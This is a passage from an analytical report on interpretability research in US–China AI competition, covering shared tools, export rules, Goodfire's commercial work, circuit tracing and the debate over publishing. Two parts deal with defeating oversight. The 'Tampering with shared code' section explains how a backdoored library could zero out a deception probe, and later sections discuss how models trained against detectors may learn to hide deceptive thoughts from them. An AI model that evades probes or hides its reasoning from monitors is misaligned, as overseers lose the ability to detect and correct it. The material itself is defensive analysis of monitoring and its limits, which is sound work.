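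Reducing the computing needed for training is also a problem for agreements that rely on monitoring large groups of chips. If a dangerous model needs 100,000 chips for three months, a 20% saving reduces that to 80,000, and inspectors who watch only sites with more than 90,000 would miss it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that the amount of computing under monitoring must grow over time or be large from the start. A day after Kaplan's article, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, raised this problem for a proposal called Plan A, which would make algorithmic progress public on the assumption that inspectors could monitor every cluster large enough to exploit it. Another forum user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the effect depends on how much computation the most dangerous capabilities need, and guessed that Anthropic's strongest models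 had used more than 10²⁶ operations.

### Gains that travel to the United States

Efficiency gains also flow from China to America. DeepSeek released the code for Engram and for its 8-bit arithmetic, so American developers can use both. In 2025 Nvidia trained its Llama-Nemotron Ultra model with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that DeepSeek had published the year before. GRPO needs less compute because it compares several answers to the same question with one another instead of using a second network to estimate how good an answer is likely to be.

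The idea of shared experts may have passed between American and Chinese companies in both directions. Dai and colleagues credit the prototype to a 2022 paper from Microsoft researchers, who had approached it as an engineering problem. DeepSeek developed the idea in 2024, and a year later Meta released Llama 4 models that send every token to a shared expert as well as to one chosen by the router. Meta's engineers could read DeepSeek's paper and examine its weights, though the similarity doesn't prove that Meta took the idea from DeepSeek.

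For now this exchange probably favours the leading American companies, which can adopt whatever DeepSeek publishes while keeping their own best methods secret. If the US government restricted interpretability research to protect the country's lead in chips, it would hold back findings that have so far saved little computation. American developers could lose access to methods that have saved far more if the Chinese government responded by stopping DeepSeek from publishing.

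## Open interpretability tools used by American and Chinese researchers

American and Chinese researchers already study models with the same free software, and teams in both countries publish feature dictionaries (trained sparse autoencoders) that anyone can download. This sharing arose without a treaty or joint programme, and a government that wanted to keep interpretability research from a rival would be acting after both countries already had these tools.

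### The shared tools

TransformerLens, the oldest of these tools, began as a substitute for private software. Neel Nanda had worked on Anthropic's interpretability team, which had an in-house program called Garcon for looking inside models. After leaving, he found that free software ran and trained models well but did little to help anyone examine them, so he wrote TransformerLens in 2022, drawing heavily on Garcon's interface. The tool records a model's activations while the model processes a text and lets the user change them partway through.

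Early versions of TransformerLens worked only with models that a programmer had rebuilt inside the library, so support for new models was often delayed. Version 3.0, which Larson (2026) announced in *TransformerLens 3.0*, keeps the model's existing code and attaches to it from outside. It works with about 9,000 models, including versions of Qwen and DeepSeek.

Bloom, Tigges and colleagues (2024) wrote *SAELens*, which trains sparse autoencoders and loads ones others have trained. NNsight, from Northeastern University in Boston, does much the same job as TransformerLens. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) describes it alongside NDIF, a service for running experiments remotely on models too large for a researcher's own computers.

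Neuronpedia is a website where people can look up a feature, read the texts that activate it and try steering a model with it. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, started it in 2023 with the neurons of GPT-2 small, using data and code from OpenAI. Neuronpedia lists Anthropic among its funders. In March 2025 Lin made the site's code and more than four terabytes of data public (Lin, 2025, *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*), so anyone can now run a private copy.

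TransformerLens has an MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change or sell the software. Decode, the organisation behind SAELens and Neuronpedia, uses the same licence for its code and data.

The main public dictionaries come from both countries. The table draws on a comparison in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

| Dictionaries | Builder | Models studied | Text used in training | Activations covered |
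|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (2024) | Google DeepMind | Google's Gemma 2 | Private | Between layers and inside them |
| Llama Scope (2024) | Fudan University | Meta's Llama 3.1 8B | Public | Between layers and inside them |
| Gemma Scope 2 (2025) | Google DeepMind | Google's Gemma 3 | Private | Between layers and inside them |
| Qwen-Scope (2026) | Alibaba | Alibaba's Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 | Private | Between layers only |

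Each release contains many dictionaries because every layer needs its own. Llama Scope has 256, with two sizes for each of four places in each of the model's 32 layers. Qwen-Scope has 544, with two for every layer of seven models.

Alibaba's terms are stricter than the MIT licence. The model card, which Qwen has also posted on the Chinese site GitCode, forbids using interpretability tools to interfere with a model's capabilities, except for scientific research. It also forbids content that violates "socialist core values". Users who break these terms automatically lose their permission.

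### From an American model to a Chinese dictionary

OpenMOSS, a research group at Fudan University in Shanghai, released Llama Scope in October 2024. The group used Meta's Llama model and SlimPajama, a public collection of text from the American company Cerebras. It also adapted the top-k autoencoder, which OpenAI researchers had published a few months earlier. This type of autoencoder keeps only the k strongest features for each activation and sets the rest to zero, so it doesn't need the penalty λ‖z‖₁ to limit the number of active features.

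The OpenMOSS group at Fudan wrote its own training software, now called Llamascopium. In the documentation, the group thanks the project that became SAELens for inspiring the design and says the library "heavily relies" on TransformerLens. Llamascopium runs on Huawei's Ascend chips, so a Chinese laboratory can use it without Nvidia hardware.

The finished dictionaries were uploaded to Neuronpedia, where a language model labels the features. Feature 24,566, from an early layer, activates on the word "hosted". A Chinese team found this feature in an American model, and another American model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, wrote its label.

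In February 2025 the Fudan group released dictionaries for a model that Neuronpedia lists as *DeepSeek-R1-Dist-Llama-8B*. DeepSeek had made the model by training Meta's Llama on answers from its own reasoning model, R1.

The transformers whose activations these dictionaries break down use a design from Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing. Each layer adds its output to a running total, following the "deep residual nets" that a team there introduced in 2015. Bucknall and colleagues cite that work as an example of how American investment in Chinese AI has benefited researchers everywhere.

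### What Alibaba did with the method

In *Qwen-Scope* (2026), Deng, Wang and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team credit OpenAI researchers for a training setting that stops features from going unused. Their practice of discarding extremely large activations comes from software by Samuel Marks and others. In two of the Qwen models, these activations appeared mostly on the first token, where attention sinks also usually form.

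The Qwen team then used the dictionaries to improve its models. Qwen models sometimes slip into Chinese while answering in another language, and the researchers noticed that a Chinese-language feature grew stronger just before this happened. During training, they penalized the model whenever that feature was unusually strong in non-Chinese text. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the share of answers with stray Chinese fell from 0.81% to 0.22%. In an 8-billion-parameter model, it fell only from 0.96% to 0.66%.

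They also worked on endless repetition, a fault too rare for ordinary reinforcement learning to correct well. They steered the model into repeating itself so that training had more bad examples to penalise. This cut repetition much more than ordinary training did. A model with 30 billion parameters trained this way also scored 82.4 on a multilingual maths test, against 77.6 with ordinary training. Five other scores differed by about a point or less.

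An earlier attempt to steer the model towards better answers failed. Steering could not supply the exact steps that hard problems need, and it risked making the text less fluent. Features were more useful for producing bad behaviour on demand than for producing good reasoning.

Alibaba Cloud wrote that interpretability can be "one of the core engines driving model evolution". The published results are more modest, as the methods mostly fix uncommon faults and sometimes lower other scores. The work is still a clear case of capability spillover, and it helps both countries. The team tested the language-switching method on Gemma and Llama as well as Qwen, and any American developer can copy it.

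The Qwen team also used the dictionaries to improve safety. It looked for safety-related features that its training examples rarely activated and generated 4,000 new examples to cover them. The resulting model handled 77.75% of safety tests correctly, compared with 72% for a model trained with extra safety examples that were not chosen by feature.

### How much the two countries share

Co-authorship shows some of this exchange. Bucknall and colleagues found that China has been American safety researchers' largest foreign partner since 2017. Their counts cover AI safety as a whole, and a paper with authors from two foreign countries counts once for each. The counts leave out 2023 and 2024, for which the data were incomplete, so they stop at about the time TransformerLens appeared.

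Counts of papers co-written by American and Chinese researchers capture little of their use of shared tools. Alibaba's researchers built on American methods without any American co-authors, so such a count would not include their work.

Neuronpedia's public list gives a rough idea of what those counts miss. In late November 2026 the site listed 37 releases, four of them from Fudan or Alibaba. Of its 43 models, 13 were Chinese, twelve from Alibaba and one from DeepSeek. Chinese models therefore make up a larger share of the models studied there than Chinese institutions do of the groups doing the research. The list is one website's selection, not a survey of the field, and Chinese teams may publish elsewhere.

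### What American law allows

US export rules don't restrict most of this exchange. The Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department enforces, generally don't apply to software or technical information that is publicly available without limits on redistribution. Posting it on an open website meets this condition. The exclusion also covers manuscripts sent to foreign co-authors, reviewers or conference organisers, if the aim is to publish them.

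A second exclusion covers the results of fundamental research, which is research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. The researchers must intend to publish and must not have accepted restrictions for commercial or national security reasons.

Both exclusions apply only to open work. If an Anthropic employee emailed a Chinese colleague confidential code for examining Claude, the export rules would apply. Even then, ordinary software often needs a licence only if the government has restricted the recipient or the intended use.

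The restrictions on a foreign organisation depend on which US government list it is on. American exporters need a licence to send items covered by the export rules to organisations on the Commerce Department's Entity List, such as Huawei. Those rules don't cover published software, so a Huawei engineer can still download TransformerLens. The Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals is much stricter, since Americans generally may not do business with anyone on it or provide them with services.

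Researchers who collaborate directly have more to check than those who download each other's code. According to Bucknall and colleagues, academics may have to screen foreign partners against sanctions lists and check whether their subject involves controlled items.

### The NeurIPS dispute

In March 2026, confusion between these lists caused a dispute at NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences. Its organisers said they could not provide services such as peer review to organisations under US sanctions, and linked to a database of names. Wired's *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics* reported that the database included companies on the Entity List and others with alleged ties to the Chinese military. The rule would have shut out researchers from Tencent and Huawei, who regularly present work at the conference. The Transmitter noted that the database covered more organisations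 than NeurIPS had to exclude.

Caixin Global (2026) reported that senior researchers resigned from their conference roles and that the China Computer Federation urged people to stay away unless the rule changed. The Standard reported in *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers* that the China Association for Science and Technology, the country's largest federation of scientists, announced a boycott. NeurIPS apologised, blamed a misunderstanding with its lawyers and replaced the link with one to the narrower list.

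The Chinese association did not reverse its decision even after the end of the American rule that had provoked it. In April The Wire China (2026) reported that the association would still not count papers accepted at NeurIPS 2026 when assessing scientists' work, and that some researchers were unsure whether to submit.

The exchange of software continued despite this. Alibaba released Qwen-Scope in April, the same month that TransformerLens 3.0 came out. SAELens can now load Alibaba's dictionaries directly, according to Decode Research's page for *qwen3.5-27b*.

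### Whether restriction would be pointless

It is too late to cut Chinese researchers off from the tools that already exist. GitCode hosts a copy of TransformerLens, a library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models, which would remain if the American original disappeared. Alibaba publishes its dictionaries both on its own site, ModelScope, and on an American one. The Fudan group could maintain its own software, although it would have to replace or take over the parts that depend on TransformerLens.

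Companies may have better unpublished tools today, as Anthropic did when it used Garcon internally before the public had anything similar. Public releases also omit details. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which tested dictionaries from Google, Fudan, OpenAI and Alibaba, notes that Alibaba did not specify how large an activation had to be before its team discarded it. Without that threshold, outsiders can use Alibaba's Qwen-Scope but can't reproduce it exactly.

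A restriction on unpublished research could therefore keep some of it from a rival, at least for a while, though it is hard to say how long. Nanda released a public counterpart to Garcon within about a year of Anthropic describing the tool, but a company trying to keep a tool secret would not describe it.

Using the same tools is a weak form of cooperation. Bucknall and colleagues define collaboration as jointly pursuing shared goals, and coordination as acknowledging shared views or agreeing to pursue common goals separately. When Alibaba uses an OpenAI method to improve a product that competes with OpenAI's, it is neither collaborating nor coordinating. Fudan and Neuronpedia come closer, because both wanted Fudan's dictionaries online. Common tools make later cooperation easier, since researchers can run each other's experiments without rewriting the software, but using them doesn't oblige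 anyone to share a discovery or report a danger.

### Tampering with shared code

Either side could also use shared tools to mislead the other. An interpretability library would be a tempting place for the kind of backdoor Bucknall and colleagues warn about, because a backdoored library could hide a problem in a model without changing the model.

Suppose v is a direction of length 1 that a probe uses to detect deception. A tampered library could show researchers

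h′ = h − (v·h)v

in place of the true activation h. The probe would then always read v·h′ = v·h − v·h = 0. In the example of the fainting patient, the feature for agreeing with the user was a = (0.8, −0.6, 0) and the activation was (7, 1, 2). The tampered library would display (3, 4, 2), and the test for agreement would give 0.8 × 3 − 0.6 × 4 = 0 instead of 5. The model would still compute with the true numbers and still flatter the patient.

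A test that compares only the model's answers with and without the library would miss this. Researchers could catch it by reading the same activations with a second tool. The code on Alibaba's model card reads them in a few lines, using general-purpose software instead of an interpretability library.

Files can also be dangerous because some formats can contain code as well as numbers. Alibaba distributes its dictionaries in one such format, PyTorch's .pt. Until early 2025, PyTorch by default ran any code in a .pt file when someone loaded it. Newer versions load only data unless the user chooses otherwise.

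An attack in 2024 targeted XZ Utils, a free compression program that many Linux systems use. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent about two years earning the maintainer's trust and then added a backdoor. A Microsoft engineer discovered it after noticing that logins took half a second too long. Part of the malicious code was only in the packaged release, so people reading the public source code would not have seen that part.

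For each release of Llamascopium, OpenMOSS publishes a signed record that ties the package to an exact version of the public source code. Users can check that nobody swapped the package before it reached them, but they still have to trust the source code or read it.

A signature cannot show that a dictionary is complete. Checking for a deliberate gap still requires training a second dictionary and comparing the two, which is easier with Llama Scope because Fudan used public text. Google and Alibaba kept their training text private, so an outsider who found a missing feature could not tell whether the text was the reason. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* partly solves this problem with dictionaries trained on public text, but they are for the chat versions of Qwen3, whereas Alibaba mostly studied the versions before chat training.

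## Goodfire and the sale of interpretability

Goodfire, a company in San Francisco, was founded to sell interpretability, and investors have put more than $200 million into it. If they are right about its prospects, at least part of the field is no longer pre-competitive.

### The company and its customers

Eric Ho, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath started Goodfire in June 2024, according to Contrary Research. McGrath, the chief scientist, had led a research team at Google DeepMind. Goodfire first raised $7 million in a round led by the venture capital firm Lightspeed. It raised another $50 million in April 2025, and Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* lists Anthropic among the investors. In February 2026 the company raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* names B Capital as the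 lead investor and Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute, a biology research centre, as partners.

OpenAI then considered buying the whole company. Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI staff were trying to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* says Altman was especially interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable if it didn't sell, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

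The two companies agreed on a smaller arrangement. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside groups that would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. Goodfire's job is to monitor training runs, find faults and help with alignment. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but it will also publish findings. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work.

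The price of more than $5 billion, over four times Goodfire's February valuation, shows that OpenAI, a leading developer, saw interpretability as worth owning. It doesn't show that Goodfire's methods work, because OpenAI never paid it and some of it may have been for scarce researchers. OpenAI seems to have wanted an explanation for its security breaches, so the methods' commercial value may lie partly in safety and doesn't by itself mean that sharing them with a rival state would be harmful.

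### What Goodfire sells

On Goodfire's platform, Silico, a customer and an AI agent run experiments on the customer's model. They usually start by finding the model's features, such as one for flattery in a chatbot. In Evo 2, the DNA model descended from Hyena, Goodfire found features for stretches of DNA that code for proteins.

Customers can trace a model's fault to its cause. Goodfire's *Understand and debug your AI model* describes a robotics team whose robot behaved unstably because of brittle features inside the model that controlled it. Once engineers have found such a feature, they can steer the model away from it, monitor it with a probe while the model runs, or change the training data that produced it.

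The company also extracts scientific knowledge from models. Before Goodfire, McGrath co-wrote a paper on drawing new chess ideas from the program AlphaZero and teaching them to a grandmaster. Goodfire has since examined a model that reads chemical marks on DNA, built by the company Prima Mente, and identified a new class of biomarkers for detecting Alzheimer's disease. Goodfire and the Mayo Clinic are looking for similar discoveries in genomics models.

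Goodfire's most ambitious service uses signals from inside a model to guide its training. McGrath calls this "intentional design" in the company's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. In ordinary training, a model learns whatever lessons a text contains. In McGrath's example, a model trained on a text that solves maths problems in the voice of a pirate learns both maths and pirate talk. He wants developers to see these lessons separately and choose which ones the model learns.

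The fainting patient from the start of this report shows how that could work. Suppose a training text contains good medical advice but also agrees with everything the patient says, and that learning from it would push the model's activation in the direction u = (1.4, 0.2, 0). Goodfire scores each feature by multiplying its direction with the push, weighting the result by the feature's strength, and averaging over the text. For a single token, medicine and agreement, which both have a strength of 5, score

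5 × (0.6 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 5 and

5 × (0.8 × 1.4 − 0.6 × 0.2) = 5.

Training on the text would therefore push the model toward flattery as strongly as toward medicine. Subtracting the agreement direction from the push leaves (0.6, 0.8, 0), which points only toward medicine.

McGrath warns that this simple subtraction fails in practice. If the data keep rewarding flattery, the model learns another way to represent it. He writes that better algorithms exist and lists published work that inspired Goodfire's algorithms, but he doesn't describe them in the essay. He says they can so far shape only relatively simple behaviour.

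### Features as rewards

Goodfire has published one training method in detail. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce hallucinations, which are false claims that a model presents as fact. Reinforcement learning works well for code and mathematics because a program can check the answers quickly. Checking a long history essay takes much longer because someone has to look up every claim. The researchers used probes as a faster substitute, on the theory that a model's activations often show that a claim is doubtful even when its text sounds certain.

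They used Gemma 3, an open-weight Google model with 12 billion parameters, and about 20,000 questions on subjects such as biology, law and history. The method had four steps:

1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out the factual claims in Gemma's answers and checked them on the web. The team trained one probe to locate such claims and another to estimate whether a claim was false.
2. When the second probe raised an alarm, Gemma had to keep the claim, retract it or correct it, and write a suitable passage.
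3. Two further probes, trained to imitate Gemini's grades, estimated whether the retraction or correction had solved the problem. Gemma itself judged whether the passage was readable and on topic. The reward was the product of these scores, so a passage that failed on any of them earned little.
4. Reinforcement learning changed Gemma's weights to earn higher rewards, over 360 training steps.

The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. It wrote 32 possible corrections or retractions for each suspect claim and used the probes to choose the best. Of every 100 hallucinations in the original model's answers, training prevented 10 by making the model more accurate. Inserting each correction directly into the answer prevented another 35 by making the model more careful in the rest of it. The corrections and retractions themselves eliminated the other 13.

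Most of the improvement therefore depends on running the probes while the model is in use. The original model, when given the same monitor and allowed to insert its own corrections, reduced hallucinations by roughly 30% without any new training. The monitor detected only 56% of the trained model's hallucinations, and the model handled 42% of those badly.

The trained model made 63.4 factual claims per answer, against 63.6 before, so it did not improve its results by saying less. Most other test scores barely moved, although the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2. Gemini helped train the probes and also graded the final answers, so the model may have learned some of Gemini's mistakes without anyone noticing. The researchers checked samples by hand to reduce this risk.

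The largest gain was in cost. Computing the rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,818, while having Gemini check everything on the web would have cost about $344,064, or 90 times as much. Goodfire still needed Gemini to label the examples used to train the probes. The probes were also better for choosing among corrections. When the researchers generated 256 possible corrections per hallucination, choosing with the probes succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than choosing with scores that Gemma wrote out.

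### What a rival could gain

A probe built for one model is of limited use to a rival, because its directions don't carry over to a model with different weights. The rival would have to train its own probe and then fix whatever problems it found. A training method that uses probes is more useful to a rival because it works on any model the rival controls, and the improvement can remain in the weights after the probes are removed.

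| Service | Goodfire's result | What another AI developer could do with the method |
|---|---|---|
| Finding faults | Explained a robot's unstable behaviour | Find similar faults in its own models |
| Stopping reasoning early | Up to 68% fewer tokens | Answer more questions with the same chips |
| Scientific discovery | New class of Alzheimer's biomarkers | Little for chatbots, more for models in biology |
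| Guiding training | 58% fewer hallucinations, including the effect of monitoring | Train for qualities that are expensive to check |

The result on reasoning shows that an inspection tool can also save money. Models sometimes reach an answer internally but keep writing out reasoning, and Goodfire used probes to detect this and stop them. At the maximum saving of 68%, a chip could produce about three times as many answers, which would matter to a Chinese company short of chips. Typical savings may be much smaller.

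Training methods still have the most potential, because developers want many qualities that nobody can check cheaply, such as sound legal advice. A probe that makes such training 90 times cheaper to supervise could let smaller laboratories afford it. It is not yet known whether the method works for these qualities. Prasad and colleagues tested it on factual errors, and they suggest trying it next on flattery and wordy code.

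Goodfire openly sells capability, telling customers in *Build AI models the way you write software* that "the same internals that make a model interpretable make it more capable". McGrath writes that Goodfire wants to learn from specialised scientific models rather than build a self-improving superintelligence. That limits the company's own projects, but a customer could use better training methods for any purpose.

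### Training against a detector

Many safety researchers object to using interpretability in training at all. If developers penalise a model whenever a detector finds bad thoughts, the model may learn to have the same thoughts in a form the detector can't see, leaving the developers with the same problem but no warning of it. *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, a forum post about McGrath's essay, raised this objection and asked whether Goodfire's plan to choose among the lessons in a text avoids it. One reply said the plan would avoid it only if developers could correctly interpret every lesson, since the training pressure would otherwise move into the parts they don't understand.

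McGrath accepts that simple versions of the technique fail in this way, and his answer is partly experimental. In the hallucination work, the reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the new model's text. The model in training could not change those activations directly, so it could fool the probes only by writing text that misled the frozen copy. The researchers found that it learned to correct errors instead. Probes also continued to work on the trained model.

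This evidence is encouraging but narrow. The experiment covered one behaviour in a fairly small model, and Prasad and colleagues say that more training might change the result. A false date in an essay is also usually an honest mistake, whereas a model deliberately deceiving its developers would have a reason to evade the probes.

McGrath also suggests keeping some tools out of training and saving them for testing. Tools used during training must take little compute, as sparse autoencoders do, but a final test can use slower ones, such as AI agents that spend a long time investigating a model. He concedes that most successful tools share assumptions about how models store concepts, so a model that learned to evade one might evade others. He also says any solution would need extensive testing before anyone used it near a frontier training run.

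A developer that trained against a set of probes to improve its product could make the same probes unreliable for an inspector from a rival state, even if it had no intention of cheating. The inspector would need to know which tools the developer had used in training, and companies have commercial reasons to keep that secret.

### What large developers publish

The biggest laboratories still give away much of their interpretability research. Google DeepMind released its Gemma Scope 2 tools for free, though the work required storing about 110 petabytes of data, according to Machine Herald (2026), a news site written by AI. In 2025, Anthropic published preventative steering, one of the training methods that inspired Goodfire. Alibaba described how it used features to train Qwen models.

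Laboratories have become more cautious about publishing. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its internal review and was delaying some "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months. The policy was not specific to interpretability, and Gemma Scope 2 came out eight months later. Amodei has made the clearest statement so far that interpretability is a commercial asset, saying in 2025 that Anthropic would try to gain an advantage from it. Anthropic could also profit from interpretability through its stake in Goodfire.

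Outsiders can learn little from published methods about how companies use them on their best models. Goodfire's paper on Gemma is public, for example, but outsiders will learn only as much about Goodfire's work in OpenAI's training runs as the two companies publish. Anthropic's redactions in METR's November report show that the company keeps some methods of speeding up AI research secret, but they do not show whether those methods include interpretability.

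Goodfire has no well-known Chinese counterpart. RealAI, a company that grew out of Tsinghua University, sells security testing for AI systems. Such testing can find a weakness without explaining the computation behind it. Alibaba does much of the same work as Goodfire, but for its own models. The exclusions for open research in US export rules would not cover a sale of Goodfire's unpublished methods to a Chinese developer.

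### What the money buys for safety

Selling interpretability also brings resources to a field that depended heavily on universities and a few large laboratories. Goodfire runs a fellowship programme, has given guest lectures at Stanford, and has described how to record activations from a model with a trillion parameters, which few universities could afford to do. Paying customers also test whether a tool is useful outside a research paper. McGrath argues that training gives the field a measure of progress it has lacked, because researchers can see whether understanding a model better leads to the behaviour they wanted.

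The agreement with OpenAI gives outside interpretability researchers a view of frontier training that academics rarely get. But OpenAI is Goodfire's client and recently tried to buy it, so Goodfire is not an ideal independent judge of the company. Customers' priorities may also shift research towards faults that annoy users, such as hallucinations, and away from rarer dangers such as deliberate deception.

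Commercial work helps other countries most when the customer also works openly. Ai2, an American research institute, publishes its models along with their training data and code. Goodfire used them to trace a decline in safety to individual training examples, then tested changes meant to reverse it without losing other improvements. Researchers in Beijing can download the same models and data and try to reproduce the result. They can't do this with a fault Goodfire finds in a closed OpenAI model, even if a Chinese model has the same fault.

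## Circuit tracing and the line between methods and findings

A company that won't let outsiders examine its closed models may still explain how it studies them. Rival countries could then share interpretability methods, which work on any model, while keeping findings about their own frontier models secret. Circuit tracing is a useful test of this idea because in March 2025 Anthropic published the method together with findings about one of its closed models.

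### How circuit tracing works

In each layer of a transformer, attention is followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. The neurons in an MLP are hard to interpret, so Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues trained a substitute made of features (*Circuit Tracing*, 2025).

They call the substitute a cross-layer transcoder. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, which reproduces the activations it receives, a transcoder takes what enters an MLP and tries to predict what comes out. Each feature reads the activations at one layer and can add to the output of that layer's MLP and of every later one. For the third layer, the prediction is

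ŷ₃ = D₁₃a₁ + D₂₃a₂ + D₃₃a₃,

where a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the feature strengths in the first three layers and each D is a learned matrix that turns them into a contribution to layer 3. Training penalises wrong predictions and, as in an SAE, the use of many features at once.

Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a "replacement model". The team's best replacement for a small 18-layer test model chose the same next token as the original in 50% of cases, on prompts where the original was right but not very confident. That is too inaccurate for studying the original, so for each prompt the researchers copy the original's attention patterns and add "error nodes" that supply the difference between the transcoder's output and the MLPs' output. The replacement's output then matches the original's exactly, but nobody can interpret the error nodes, and the replacement may still reach the answer by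 different steps.

In the corrected model, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier in the computation. A feature's contribution is its strength multiplied by a weight. Researchers draw the features as points and the contributions as arrows, and call the result an attribution graph. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program keeps only the most influential parts. This typically removes nine out of ten points, and the graph then explains about 20% less of the model's behaviour.

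### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic had released five months earlier. The transcoder had 30 million features. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The model might have memorised the link between the two cities, or it might first have worked out that Dallas is in Texas.

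The graph contained both routes. To see how to read it, suppose that the feature for saying "Austin" receives input from a Texas feature with strength 4 and weight 0.5, a "say a capital" feature with strength 3 and weight 0.4, and a Dallas feature with strength 5 and weight 0.1. The error nodes add 0.3. (These numbers are invented.) The total is

4 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.4 + 5 × 0.1 + 0.3 = 4.

Half of the input comes from the Texas feature, so the graph predicts that switching that feature off would cut the input from 4 to 2. The direct route from Dallas supplies only 0.5.

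A graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested its predictions on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and Haiku named other state capitals. They then replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". A model that had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin would not have done this.

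Lindsey and colleagues write that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The method can show what information attention moved between tokens but not why. Lindsey and colleagues also warn that a safety audit based on the method would have a significant chance of missing a dangerous computation.

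### What Anthropic released

The two papers came with advice on training transcoders, code for a viewer to explore the graphs, and interactive graphs of Haiku's computations. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced a free library that draws such graphs for open-weight models. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote the library as Anthropic fellows. It first supported small versions of Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.2.

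| Item | Released? | What a rival could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas, training advice and rules for simplifying graphs | Yes | Build the same tool for its own closed models |
| Viewer for exploring graphs | Yes | Avoid designing one, which Lindsey and colleagues found essential |
| Library and transcoders for open-weight models | Yes | Start work at once, and adapt the code to other models |
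| Selected findings about Haiku | Yes | Learn how the model refuses requests and when it fails to |
| Haiku's weights and its transcoder | No | Trace any prompt, including in search of new weaknesses |

Most of what Anthropic released helps a rival understand its own models. By August 2025 anyone could trace circuits in an Alibaba model on Neuronpedia's *Qwen3-4B* page. The documentation for the *circuit-tracer* library (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) now lists Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters, Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. A Chinese company that wanted to do the same for a closed model would have to pay to train a transcoder, but would not need Anthropic's permission or help.

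### The argument over publishing

Safety researchers had argued about such releases two years earlier, after H3 and Hyena drew on Anthropic's work on induction heads. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) thought there was no general answer. A discovery might improve a model directly or give engineers an idea for a new design. Good tools might also speed up ordinary development by quickly showing whether a model had learned what its developers wanted. Very few capability gains had depended on interpretability so far, but Hobbhahn and Chan suspected this was only because the field was not yet good enough to help anyone. They expected better tools to be more useful for both safety and capabilities.

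Hobbhahn and Chan suggested deciding case by case whether to publish, by weighing how much a result helps safety against how much it helps capabilities. They considered basic insights into how networks work the most dangerous to publish, because these can change how everyone designs and trains models. Probes seemed less risky, and a paper reporting one more circuit carried very little risk. A worried author could first send a draft to a few trusted people, then post it on a forum for safety researchers, and only later release it as a preprint or at a conference. They advised caution at each step because nobody can take back a publication, and because a few results will do most of the good or harm, so several harmless papers are poor evidence that a major discovery will be harmless too.

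The Dallas graph is near the safest end of this scale because it describes just one more circuit. The circuit tracing method is riskier because developers can use it to debug and improve their own models. A plan to share methods and protect findings assumes the reverse, that findings are riskier than methods. The two views differ because Hobbhahn and Chan worried about AI progress in general, whereas a government also worries about what a rival learns about particular models.

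In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Soares (2023) argued that researchers should stop publishing once their understanding could significantly advance AI capabilities. He guessed that the field was not close to that point, and he accepted that secrecy would slow its growth. But he expected interpretability to produce serious capability gains before it made AI safe. He suggested that researchers from different organisations form a network, share results freely inside it and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. He also thought it much more urgent to stop publishing research aimed directly at capabilities.

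One commenter replied that Soares was treating interpretability as a search for a few big insights, when much of it consists of building tools, which improve because thousands of people use them, complain and fix small faults. The commenter would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner if, in five years, everyone could look inside their models fairly easily. Another feared that under secrecy, teams that don't worry about safety would make the fastest progress. A third wanted researchers to start preparing for secrecy immediately, with confidentiality agreements and lists of trusted people, because a network would be hard to build quickly.

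Hobbhahn and Chan also collected opinions from other researchers. Neel Nanda, who wrote TransformerLens, thought choosing what to study mattered more than choosing what to publish, since most research that would do direct harm if published is probably not worth doing. Stephen Casper made a similar point. A contributor who signed as Lucius disagreed that researchers could simply pick safe topics. He thought detecting deception reliably would require understanding models well enough to write a program as good as GPT-2 by hand, and that anyone who understood them that well could probably also make much better ones.

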